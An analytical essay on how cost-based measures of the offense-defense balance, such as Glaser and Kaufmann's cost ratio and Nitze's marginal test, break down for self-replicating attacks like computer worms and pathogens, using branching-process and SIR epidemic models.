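# Self-replicating attacks and the limits of cost-based measures of offense and defense

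## How the balance between attack and defense is measured in costs

The offense-defense balance is a security studies term for how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Scholars first applied it to armies fighting over territory and have since extended it to other kinds of conflict, most often cyberattacks. They call it offense dominance when attack has the advantage. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that offense dominance makes states more afraid of each other and more inclined to strike first, which is why people have tried to measure the balance.

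Most measures compare what the attacker and the defender have to spend. This works well for missiles, because an attacker has to buy another missile for each new target, so spending grows with the damage. It works much less well for a computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. The attacker pays to write the worm and releases it once, and the cost is the same whether it reaches a hundred machines or a million.

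A self-replicating attack, such as a computer worm or a contagious pathogen, makes copies that make further copies, so it spreads without more spending by the attacker. Epidemiologists describe this spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that each copy makes under given conditions, including defenses. The attack grows if R is above one and dies out if R stays below one. Its speed also depends on the generation time, which is the average time between when a copy is made and when it makes its own copies.

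Suppose that every infected machine infects two others an hour after its own infection, and that its owner then cleans it. R is 2, the generation time is one hour, and one infected machine leads to 1,024 infected machines after ten hours. The doubling time, which is how long the number of active copies takes to double during exponential growth, is also one hour. It would be half an hour if R were 4, and a little over seven hours if R were 1.1.

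None of these quantities appears in the classic cost measures, whose authors had conventional war in mind.

### The cost ratio

The standard definition comes from Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), which responded to complaints that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of its central variable and no way to measure it. The paper proposes dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. More generally, the cost ratio is what an attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender has spent. Larger values favor defense.

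Say a defender has spent $10 billion on the army that guards a province, and an attacker would need a $30 billion army to take it. The cost ratio is 3. If a new weapon then lets the attacker take the province with a $15 billion army, the ratio falls to 1.5. The balance has moved toward offense even though the defender's army is the same size.

Glaser and Kaufmann chose a ratio because it links resources to military capability. In the example, when the ratio is 3, an attacker who can spend $20 billion fails and one who can spend $40 billion succeeds. When it is 1.5, both succeed. An analyst can therefore work out what the attacker is able to do from the ratio and the amount each state can spend, but not from either alone. Even a high ratio does not make a defender safe, since a rich enough attacker can still afford the attack.

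A ratio is ambiguous on its own, so Glaser and Kaufmann want the analyst to specify several things before quoting one, including the attacker's goal and the losses it will accept. The goal matters because seizing a strip of land along the border takes a smaller force than conquering the whole country. The acceptable losses are the lives and equipment the attacker is willing to lose in the war, separate from the money it spends on forces beforehand. A government that would tolerate 100,000 dead may manage with a smaller army than one that would stop at 10,000.

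The ratio is also calculated as if both sides make the best decisions available to them. Otherwise a general's blunder would count as a shift in the balance. The ratio applies only to a specific pair of states, because geography differs between pairs. An army that could cross the Rhine might be unable to cross the English Channel. The ratio therefore describes one kind of attack between two particular countries, and calling a whole era offense-dominant requires generalizing from many such pairs.

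### Whether defense is cheaper at the margin

A related test came out of the American debate over missile defense. In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles. *Star Wars* (Donohue, 1994) recounts that analysts in the 1960s had already concluded that the Soviet Union could add warheads much more cheaply than the United States could add defenses against them, and that this conclusion did a lot to persuade Washington to accept strict limits on anti-missile systems.

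Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned the objection into an official criterion in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. New defenses would have to work, survive an attack on themselves, and be "cost effective at the margin". Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more unit. Extra defense had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add offense to overcome it. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) also quotes a fuller version from 1986, which counts the Soviet cost of developing countermeasures as well as the cost of additional missiles.

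The State Department explained the reasoning behind the cost test in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Critics feared that American defenses would set off a Soviet buildup, but Moscow would have a strong reason not to start one if every addition to the offense cost more than the defense needed to defeat it. The department fairly called this "much more than an economic argument", because the test is a prediction about an arms race. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), Michael Krepon describes the test's domestic use as a way around officials who hoped that ambitious defenses would block arms-control deals. The defenses they wanted could not meet the standard, which sounded so reasonable that they could hardly object to it.

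The marginal test can give a different result from Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio because it ignores what the two sides have already spent. If a shield costs $50 billion and an attacker needs a $100 billion missile force to overwhelm it, the cost ratio is 2, which favors the defender. But if one more missile costs $10 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $30 million, further spending by both sides favors the attacker.

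Between 1984 and 1986, Donohue led the first detailed attempt to put numbers into the test, a study at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The team simulated Soviet attacks of roughly 4,000 to more than 23,000 warheads against two possible defensive systems. One relied entirely on rocket-propelled interceptors, and the other added lasers in orbit. In the simulated arms race, the Soviet Union added warheads and the United States added interceptors. The ratio of defensive to offensive cost was between 1.5 and 5.8, with higher values for more demanding goals, such as protecting 90 percent of the value under attack. Dividing offensive by defensive cost instead, to match the cost ratio, gives values from about 0.67 to 0.17.

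These results look worse for SDI because many of the assumptions behind them favored the defense. The team assumed that the system would be working within 50 seconds of a launch and that its sensors could tell warheads from light decoys. It also assumed that the satellites would last 15 years, although only about half of a sample of 78 military spacecraft had lasted five. Later work on possible breakthroughs identified very light interceptors as the only space-based option that might pass the cost test, and Donohue still rated that as highly uncertain.

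The results also depended heavily on how costs were counted. The study left out both sides' research and development costs because there was no reasonable basis for estimating them. It also left out what the Soviet Union had already spent on its existing missiles, while nearly all of the American spending was still to come. Many SDI advocates based their estimates of Soviet missile costs on the American MX. The United States built only 100 MX missiles and spread the whole development cost over them, so this method made Soviet missiles look very expensive. RAND used a wider range of American missiles instead.

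Claims in the public debate differed even more. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, from 1985, cites a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the shield, but concludes that the cost comparison was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. I would not average these claims. The RAND figures deserve more weight than either, because the team built them from engineering data and the result went against the defense even though the assumptions favored it.

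### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, put these measures on a more general footing. They start from a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition. It takes the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D and gives the degree of success S that the attacker can expect:

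E[S] = F(A, D)

Success can be the chance of winning or a quantity, such as the area of land an army captures. The investments can be in dollars or in capabilities, such as armored divisions.

The older measures can be derived from this function by finding the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success against a given D, then comparing that A with D. Garfinkel and Dafoe divide D by A, so a larger number means an easier attack, the reverse of the cost ratio. Apart from this inversion, Glaser and Kaufmann's definition is the special case in which success is all or nothing and the attacker wants certainty.

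In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones illustrated the balance with an attacker who must invest $3 million to beat a defender who invests $1 million, a ratio of 3:1. If that ratio is fixed, an attacker must invest $6 million to beat a defender who invests $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid assuming a fixed ratio by tying it to what the defender has actually spent, so that it can change as the spending changes.

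There are good reasons to expect the balance to change with the amount spent. A wall along half a border does little against an attacker who can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of cost. Germany took advantage of the gap in its successful 1940 invasion.

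Their model of software flaws shows the effect in numbers. A program has N flaws. Attacker and defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker profits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected haul is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has not found. For a program with ten flaws, the formula gives these values:

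| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort needed for one usable flaw | Cost ratio | Usable flaws if the attacker matches the defender's effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 10 | impossible | none | 0 |

The cost ratio falls by almost two thirds and then rises again, while the software and the search methods stay the same. Once defensive effort exceeds nine units, attackers find fewer than one usable flaw on average, however much effort they spend.

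A model of a ground invasion gives similar results. The front has ten possible points of attack, each with room for one unit of force, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If both armies have one unit, the attacker masses its whole unit at a single point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, and with five each, none do.

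Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. More resources help the attacker at first, because the defender leaves gaps to exploit, but they favor the defender once investment is high enough to cover every gap. The defender's later advantage depends on full coverage being possible and on that coverage stopping the attack.

Missile defense probably fails that condition. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. The defender cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. So if both sides increase their spending at a constant ratio, the attacker keeps gaining an advantage.

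These are simple models, not measurements, but the pattern held when Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed their assumptions, and it also appears in an earlier, much more detailed model of ground war. For self-replicating attacks, the more serious limit is that each model has only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored the question in depth, and they left attacks with pathogens to future work. A replicator adds to its own numbers in every round, which causes problems for the cost ratio.

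### The cost ratio and the loss ratio

Popular arguments about cheap attacks often rely on the loss ratio, which is the defender's losses for each dollar the attacker spends. People confuse it with the cost ratio because both compare the attacker's dollars with the defender's.

Suppose a $500 million warship carries $20 million worth of defenses, and an attacker has to fire 50 anti-ship missiles, at $1 million each, to get one through. The ship costs 500 times as much as one missile, but that ratio overstates the advantage of offense because it leaves out the missiles that the defenses stop. The full attack costs $50 million, so the loss ratio is 10, meaning that a successful attack destroys ten times what it costs. The cost ratio, which compares the attacker's spending with the $20 million spent on the ship's defenses, is 2.5. This favors defense, because the attacker has to spend more than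 the defender did.

Nitze's test concerns the cost of adding enough protection to defeat one more missile. Costlow, an analyst who supports missile defense, confuses this with the cost of the target. He points out that the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion and that a weapon able to sink it would surely cost far less, and concludes that the carrier also fails the test. But $13 billion is what the United States would lose with the ship, which is much more than the cost of protecting it against one more missile.

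Costlow's stronger and main objection is that the marginal test leaves out the value of what a defense protects. If the United States intercepted ten North Korean warheads on their way to major cities, nobody sensible would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. Whether a defense is worth buying depends on the value it protects, which the loss ratio includes. The marginal test is a way to judge whether an opponent could profitably outbuild the defense. Even for that purpose, Costlow notes, anyone using it has to assume that the opponent knows the relative costs, has the money for a race and wants to run one.

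For a worm, the two numbers can differ greatly. If an author spends $100,000 on a worm that does $1 billion of damage, the loss ratio is 10,000. That ratio doesn't measure the cost of stopping the worm, which might have been the cost of installing a free update on time. The ratio also changes as the worm spreads, because the damage on the tenth day may be many times the damage on the first, even though the author has spent nothing more.

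## How a self-replicating attack grows and what limits it

### Exponential growth

A worm can do more damage on its tenth day than on its first because its copies also make copies. If each copy makes R others on average, the first copy leads to R^n copies in the nth generation. When R is 2, the tenth generation has about a thousand copies, the twentieth about a million, and the thirtieth about a billion.

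Most of the growth comes at the end. The thirtieth generation has 1,073,741,824 copies, one more than all the earlier generations combined. Stopping the attack one generation sooner prevents about half of the total, which is why the response delay (the time from release to an effective countermeasure) matters so much to defenders.

The formula counts generations, so converting it to time requires the generation time T. The number of active copies at time t is R^(t/T), and the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R. Thirty doublings take 150 days at five days each, a plausible pace for a respiratory virus. They take just over four minutes at 8.5 seconds each, roughly the early pace of the 2003 worm Slammer.

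### The threshold at R equal to one

If R is below one, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the expected number of copies from one release, counting the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 2 copies when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. As R approaches one, small changes in R change the total greatly.

The average outbreak size can be misleading, because a few long chains account for most of it. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) gives an example in which three in ten infected people infect three others each and the rest infect nobody, so R is 0.9. Seventy percent of these outbreaks end with the first case. The average is still ten cases, so the other 30 percent average 31.

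Monkeypox behaved like this in the 1980s. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R_0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, analyzed surveillance data from the Democratic Republic of Congo for 1980 to 1984 and estimated R at 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. (Epidemiologists write R_0 for R at the start of an outbreak, before hosts become immune.) An R of 0.30 means about 1.4 human cases for each infection from an animal. The estimate uses the formula above in reverse to get R from the average size of a chain alone. This is useful because counting the cases in a chain is much easier than finding out who infected whom.

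Below the threshold, an attacker must make twice as many releases to do twice the damage, much as with missiles. The size of the target population hardly matters. For epidemics on networks, *Stochastic epidemics in a heterogeneous community* (2020) gives a limit on total infections when R is at most one, regardless of population size. A single release with an R of 0.9 leads to about ten cases on average, whether in a city of a million or a country of 300 million.

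The threshold is less reliable when conditions fluctuate. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R_0 below one* (2021) shows that the expected size of an outbreak can then grow exponentially even though R averages less than one. Suppose a copy is equally likely to land where R stays at 1.5 for ten generations or where it stays at 0.3. The expected number of descendants in the tenth generation is about 29, nearly all of them from the place where R is 1.5, whereas a calculation using the average R of 0.9 would give about 0.35. A defender who knows only that R averages 0.9 across a country may be missing a region where the attack is growing.

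### How an outbreak can die out by chance

An R above one makes a large outbreak possible but does not guarantee one. The first copy may fail to make any others, or it may make two that both fail. Let q be the probability that the whole line from one copy eventually dies out, and let p0, p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities that a copy makes exactly zero, one, two or more others. Then

q = p0 + p1 × q + p2 × q² + p3 × q³ + ...

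Each term covers one way for the line to end. The first copy makes no others, or it makes one whose line dies out, or two whose lines both die out, and so on. This is the standard equation for a branching process, a model in which individuals reproduce independently of each other. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, state the general result that the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution, and that it is less than one only if R is above one.

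To get a number, the equation needs a distribution for how many copies each copy makes. If an infected host has a small, independent chance of infecting each of a very large number of others, that number follows a Poisson distribution, and the equation simplifies to

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

With R of 2, q is about 0.20. A simple way to find it is to put q = 0 into the right-hand side and keep putting the result back in, which gives 0.135, 0.177, 0.193, 0.199 and so on toward 0.203. Miller points out that these intermediate values are the probabilities that the outbreak is over within one generation, two generations and so on. In two thirds of the outbreaks that die out, the first copy makes no others.

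The extinction probability depends on how evenly the copies reproduce as well as on R. All the rows below have an R of 2.

| How many others each copy makes | Share of copies that make none | Chance of dying out from one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisson distribution | 14% | 20% |
| 3 with probability 2/3, otherwise none | 33% | 37% |
| Random, with very variable infectious periods | 33% | 50% |
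| 20 with probability 1/10, otherwise none | 90% | 92% |

The fourth row comes from *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009), which shows that the chance of extinction is 1/R if infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. The last row is an extreme case of superspreading, in which a few hosts cause most of the infections. Milder versions are common. According to *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*, the virus behind COVID-19 spread about as unevenly as the original SARS virus.

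Uneven spreading helps the defender less than the table suggests. The average across all outbreaks is still R^n, so if 92 percent die out, the survivors must average about twelve times R^n. The attacker can also release more copies, which costs almost nothing for a worm. If m copies start separate lines, they all die out with probability q^m. Two copies are enough to bring the risk of failure below 5 percent in the Poisson case, and about 35 are enough in the last row.

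### How far a large outbreak goes

An outbreak that survives its early generations grows until it begins to run out of hosts. Epidemiologists usually describe this with the SIR model, in which every host is susceptible, infected or recovered, and recovered hosts are immune. The model assumes that all hosts mix with one another and that no new hosts arrive.

The model gives the share of hosts, z, that a large outbreak eventually infects. Britton derives it by asking how a host could avoid infection. With N hosts in total, zN of them become infected at some point, and each of those makes R infectious contacts spread evenly over the population. The average host therefore receives R × z contacts during the outbreak. If contacts are random, the probability of receiving none is e^(−Rz), and this has to equal the share of hosts that escape:

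1 − z = e^(−Rz)

*Bounds on R_0 and final epidemic size* (2026) explains that z = 0 is always a solution and corresponds to an outbreak that dies out early. If R is above one, there is exactly one other solution, which gives the size of a large outbreak. That size is 18 percent of hosts when R is 1.1, 58 percent when R is 1.5, 80 percent when R is 2 and 94 percent when R is 3.

When R is 2, 20 percent of hosts escape a large outbreak, and the chance of early extinction is also 20 percent. The two figures match because Poisson spreading leads to the same equation for both. When spreading is more uneven, the chance of extinction rises, but Miller finds that a large outbreak still reaches about the same share of hosts if all hosts are equally susceptible.

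Britton checked the theory with 10,000 simulated epidemics in a community of 1,000 people, with R of 1.5 and highly variable infectious periods. The theory predicts that 66.7 percent of the epidemics will die out early and that the rest will infect about 583 people each. In the simulations, 67.8 percent died out early, and nearly all the others ended within 100 people of the predicted size.

This slowdown is called saturation. If 100 of a million vulnerable machines are infected at the start and R is again 2, Miller's generation-by-generation version of the model gives about 3,170 new infections in the fifth generation, close to the 3,200 that pure doubling would give. The tenth generation adds about 77,000 instead of 102,400. New infections peak in the twelfth generation, at 150,000 instead of 410,000, and by the end of the outbreak about 797,000 machines have been infected.

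The outbreak starts to shrink once only half of the machines are still vulnerable, because an infected machine's two contacts then produce one new infection on average. The total still ends up well above half, because many machines are infected at that point and keep infecting others as the outbreak shrinks. If defenders had protected half of the machines beforehand, the outbreak could not have grown. Threshold coverage is the share of hosts that must be protected to bring R below one.

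The 80 percent figure is usually too high for real populations, because some hosts are more susceptible than others. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the largest outbreak happens when all hosts are equally susceptible. When susceptibility varies, the most susceptible hosts tend to catch the infection first, and the remaining hosts are harder to infect. But if the two populations have the same average resistance instead, the uniform one can have the smaller outbreak.

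### What "potentially unbounded" means

The harm from a self-replicating attack is finite, because the attack cannot infect more hosts than exist. People sometimes call the harm potentially unbounded, which can reasonably mean only that the attacker's budget does not limit it.

The results above make this more exact. Suppose the attacker releases m copies against H vulnerable hosts, and each infection causes a loss of L. If R is below one, the expected harm is roughly

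m × L / (1 − R)

The number of hosts does not appear, and the harm is proportional to the number of releases. If R is above one, it is roughly

(1 − q^m) × z × H × L

Here the harm is proportional to the number of hosts. The number of releases affects only the first factor, which is already above 99 percent for three copies in the Poisson case with R of 2. If there are a million vulnerable machines and each infection costs $1,000, the expected harm from those three copies is about $790 million. With 100 million machines, the same three copies cause about $79 billion in expected harm. The attacker could raise R by spending more on a better design, but going from 2 to 3 increases the harm by less than a fifth.

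In Miller's simulations, small outbreaks were about the same size whether the population was 100 or 1,000, because they would have died out even with unlimited hosts. Large outbreaks would have grown forever with unlimited hosts, and stopped only because they ran out of hosts. The word "unbounded" is therefore accurate when hosts are unlimited. For a real attack, it is a warning that the limit on harm depends on the number of vulnerable hosts. The defender may be able to change that number, and the attacker does not have to pay for the hosts.

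A self-replicating attack can also have a low limit. A worm that infects only one model of industrial controller can infect at most 500 units if only 500 are in use, even if R is 10.

A larger population gives the defender little extra time. Britton shows that the duration of a large outbreak increases with the logarithm of the number of hosts. With a thousand times as many hosts, the growth phase has about ten more doublings, which take less than a minute and a half at 8.5 seconds each.

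The formula for the harm above the threshold covers a single outbreak in which each host can be infected only once. If immunity fades or new vulnerable hosts keep arriving, the replicator can persist and the losses keep adding up. Machines that build their own copies differ from both cases because they do not need existing hosts and are limited by energy, heat and materials.

### Networks, early host death and copying errors

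The standard model assumes that any host can infect any other, which is not true of real networks. *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (2026) studies populations made up of large groups with weak links between them. Suppose three companies have networks of equal size, and an outbreak in one has a 10 percent chance of crossing to each of the others. According to the paper's formula, an outbreak that takes off in one network has an 81 percent chance of staying there, a 16 percent chance of spreading to exactly one other and a 3 percent chance of spreading to both. If R is 2 inside each network, such an outbreak infects about a third of all the machines on average, compared with 80 percent in the standard model.

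This protection disappears quickly as the links get stronger. If the chance of crossing is 90 percent, the outbreak reaches all three networks 97 percent of the time. A defender who relies on separation therefore needs to know how good the separation is, because a single forgotten connection could remove most of the protection.

An attack can also limit its own spread by destroying its hosts too early. In Britton's model, R is the rate of infectious contacts multiplied by the average time a host stays infectious. If an infected machine infects one other every two hours and stays infectious for four hours, R is 2. If the worm crashes each machine after 90 minutes, R falls to 0.75 and the worm dies out.

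Drawing attention has a similar effect, because defenders then disconnect or clean the machine. Li and Knickerbocker, in *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens*, note that a worm writer can doom a worm by making it too aggressive, and they expect worm writers to give up some speed for stealth as detection improves. They also describe how a worm can avoid this limit by spreading quietly and doing its damage later. Early host death therefore mainly limits attacks that start doing damage upon infection.

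Copying errors are a problem mainly for biological replicators. If only a share Q of copies are accurate, and inaccurate ones cannot reproduce, the accurate line has a reproduction number of R × Q. With R of 2, more than half of the copies must be accurate for that line to grow. If any error is fatal, a genome of 10,000 letters needs an error rate below about one per 14,000 letters. Real genomes can tolerate more, since many errors are harmless. The biologist Manfred Eigen and his colleagues developed the general theory that a population cannot preserve its genetic information once errors pass a certain rate. Alexander and Day mention that doctors might exploit this with drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate until it dies out.

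Software can check its own copies and discard the bad ones, so copying errors hardly limit a worm.

### Parasites among replicators

Replicators that evolve for long enough can develop parasites, which are copies that use other copies' machinery to reproduce without contributing any. *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) explains this with a simple replicator made up of instructions for building a copying machine and a tag that the machine recognizes. A mutant that loses the instructions but keeps the tag still gets copied. It is also shorter, so copying it is faster and takes fewer materials.

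The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had seen something like this in early laboratory experiments, where RNA molecules evolved into much shorter ones that kept little more than the tag. If all the replicators share one well-mixed environment, the parasites can crowd out the complete copies. Then nothing is left to build the copying machines, and the population collapses.

A replicator can evolve defenses against parasites, but they slow its own reproduction too. In Koonin and colleagues' model, a defense of strength e keeps out a parasite that copies itself s times as fast as the replicator only if

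(1 + e) / (1 + αe) > s

where α measures how costly the defense is to the replicator. If α is 0.5, the left-hand side never reaches 2, so no defense of this kind can stop a parasite that is twice as fast. If α is 0.1, a defense of strength 1.25 or so is enough. A successful defense has another problem, which is that it becomes a pure cost once the parasites are gone. Replicators without it then reproduce faster and take over, and parasites can invade again.

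The paper claims that parasites are inevitable, partly on thermodynamic grounds. One reviewer, Eric van Nimwegen, accepted the evolutionary reasoning but thought the thermodynamics was irrelevant and doubted that the argument covered every conceivable replicator. The authors defended the physics but said they were not claiming a mathematical proof or a model of every possible system. The evolutionary argument seems sound without the physics, but it supports the weaker conclusion that parasites are likely wherever replicators vary, compete and share copying machinery.

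Parasites are therefore a poor defense against most attacks. A worm that spreads in minutes leaves no time for parasites to evolve, and its copies do not normally vary at random. Pathogens do vary, but Koonin and colleagues note that dividing a population into compartments can allow replicators and parasites to persist together, and separate hosts probably have the same effect. Parasites could matter more for replicators that persist over very many generations.

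### Mutations that help the attack

Mutation can also turn an attack that was dying out into one that grows. A replicator with R below one makes a limited number of copies, but any of them might have a mutation that raises R above one. Alexander and Day model this for pathogens that have just jumped to a new species and are still poorly adapted to it. Large genetic changes, such as several mutations at once or an exchange of genes with another strain, strongly affect the risk of this happening. A higher mutation rate usually increases the risk too, but can reduce it when harmful mutations are possible.

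Even below the threshold of one, a higher R gives an attack more chances to produce a mutant that can spread on its own. Suppose one new infection in 1,000 produces such a mutant. A release with R of 0.5 leads to one new infection on average, so it takes about 1,000 releases to produce one mutant. With R of 0.9, each release leads to nine new infections, and it takes about 111 releases. With R of 0.99, it takes about ten. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* likewise found that raising R can markedly increase the chance of emergence even while R stays below one. A defense that only just stops an attack from growing therefore leaves a risk that a stronger defense would mostly remove.

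Mutants can also get around a specific defense, such as immunity in some hosts. *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* finds that this is most likely when an intermediate share of hosts is resistant. If few hosts are resistant, a mutant that can infect them gains little, and if nearly all are, the original pathogen dies out before it has made many copies, so it has few chances to mutate. An intermediate level of resistance still reduces infections from the original strain.

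The same process can take a replicator out of its designers' control. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can pass from person to person. *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* describes this virus as designed to have R below one but able to evolve higher transmissibility. It has done so repeatedly. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* explains that the vaccine virus can accumulate mutations as it circulates in communities with low vaccination coverage, until it spreads and paralyzes people much as wild poliovirus does.

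Scientists then engineered a more stable version of the type 2 vaccine to prevent this, and many countries have used it since 2021. But Doté, Joffret and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus strains from the novel oral polio vaccine*, report that viruses detected in the Central African Republic in 2023 had exchanged genetic material with related viruses and so lost all of the changes that made the vaccine safe. The vaccine's designers had decades of data on how the old one failed, and had tried to block the known routes. An attacker would have much less reason to be confident that a released pathogen would stay in one region or stop after a few generations.

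Computer worms change in a more controlled way. Li and Knickerbocker describe worms that encrypt each copy with a different key, so that scanners looking for a fixed pattern miss them, and worms that receive new versions from their author over a command channel. The first method is part of the original design and takes no extra effort as the worm spreads. The second gives the author some control after release, but the author has to keep working to stay ahead of the defenders.

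## Where the cost ratio fails and where it still works

### Fixed and marginal costs

An attacker's costs have two parts. The fixed cost, F, pays for preparation, such as designing and testing a weapon, and is the same however many victims there are. The marginal cost, m, is what each additional victim costs. An ordinary attack on n victims therefore costs

F + m × n

A self-replicating attack that spreads on its own costs only F.

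*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes much the same distinction for online crime, separating attacks whose costs hardly depend on the number of users attacked from attacks that take effort for each user. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, formalizes the distinction by calling an attack scalable when C(2N) is far below 2 × C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. Worms and mass phishing emails are scalable. Herley points out that most types of attack are not, because any step done by hand, such as researching each victim of a scam, adds a cost per victim.

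If each victim loses L, an ordinary attack on n victims has a loss ratio of L × n / (F + m × n), which can never exceed L / m. A con artist who spends $100 of effort on each victim and takes $1,000 from each has a loss ratio below 10, however many victims there are. For a replicator, the ratio is L × n / F, which grows in proportion to the number of victims.

Suppose a worm costs $1 million to develop and has an R of 2, so that a large outbreak infects about 80 percent of vulnerable hosts, and each infection causes $1,000 in losses. With a million vulnerable hosts, the losses are $800 million and the loss ratio is 800. With a billion, the same worm causes $800 billion in losses and the ratio is 800,000. The cost ratio also depends on the number of hosts. If every owner spends a dollar on protection that the worm happens to get around, the cost ratio is 1 with a million hosts and 0.001 with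 a billion.

Herley disputes the claim that any attack is free, which people now also make about AI-driven worms. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. Turning access into money is also hard. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by irreversible transfer. Thieves can use each mule for only one or two transfers. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

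A thief who uses a worm may pay only F to spread it but still pay m to profit from each victim, so ordinary cost measures work for the profit-making part of the crime. They don't help with an attacker who only wants to disable machines or make people ill.

### What changes at the threshold

The cost per victim also comes back when R falls below one. Each release then leads to 1/(1 − R) infections on average, so an attacker who pays c for each release pays

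m = c × (1 − R)

for each victim. If a release costs $1,000, a victim costs $200 when R is 0.8 and $20 when R is 0.98. The cost per victim reaches zero when R is one.

Suppose there are a billion hosts, R is 2 without protection, and it costs $10 to protect a host. Protecting 40 percent of them costs $4 billion and lowers R to 1.2. An outbreak that takes off then infects 31 percent of the 600 million unprotected hosts, or about 188 million, and causes $188 billion in losses. If spreading follows a Poisson distribution, about one release in three takes off, so the attacker needs about three tries on average.

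Protecting 60 percent costs $6 billion and lowers R to 0.8, so each release causes about five infections. To infect 188 million hosts, the attacker now needs at least 38 million releases, which cost $38 billion. The standard model gives a higher figure, about 91 million releases at a cost of $91 billion, because later releases have fewer hosts left to infect.

The next table gives the attacker's total cost, including the $1 million for development, for a small goal and a large one.

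| Coverage | R | Defenders' spending | Infections from one release | Cost of 1 million infections | Cost of 188 million infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.2 | $4 billion | 188 million, if it takes off | $1 million | $1 million |
| 49% | 1.02 | $4.9 billion | 20 million, if it takes off | $1.03 million | $41 billion |
| 51% | 0.98 | $5.1 billion | 50 on average | $22 million | $50 billion |
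| 60% | 0.8 | $6 billion | 5 on average | $202 million | $91 billion |

For the small goal, the attacker's cost jumps at 50 percent coverage, where R is exactly one. Raising coverage from 49 to 51 percent costs the defenders $200 million and makes the attack about 20 times as expensive. For the large goal, the jump comes at lower coverage, as soon as a single outbreak is too small to achieve the goal.

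Protection bought well above the threshold hardly affects the attacker's costs. Going from 20 to 40 percent coverage costs $2 billion and adds about $1,600 to the attacker's expected costs, for one or two extra tries. It also shrinks a large outbreak from about 514 million hosts to 188 million, which saves $326 billion. The cost ratio leaves out this saving, so by that measure the $2 billion is wasted.

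An R below one doesn't guarantee a cost ratio that favors defense. At 60 percent coverage, the ratio is about 15 for the large goal but 0.03 for the small one, because the defenders have paid to protect 600 million hosts and the attacker wants only one million. That result is normal for an ordinary attack, and an analyst can interpret it as usual.

All of this assumes that any host is equally likely to contact any other and that protection never fails. If protection works on only 80 percent of the hosts that have it, 60 percent coverage leaves R at 1.04, so the attack still grows. Uneven coverage can be worse. Suppose the billion hosts belong to two separate networks of equal size, one with 90 percent coverage and the other with 30 percent. The average is still 60 percent, but R is 1.4 in the second network, and a large outbreak there infects about 179 million hosts.

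If each release cost $1 instead of $1,000, the 91 million releases would cost $91 million, and the cost ratio for the large goal would be about 0.015. A worm with R just below one can therefore still be a serious threat if its author can release copies almost for free.

### How Glaser and Kaufmann's conditions hold up

One of Glaser and Kaufmann's conditions is that the attacker's goal be specified, but above the threshold this may make no difference to the ratio. At 40 percent coverage in the example, infecting one million hosts costs the same as infecting 188 million, so the ratio is the same for a nuisance and a catastrophe.

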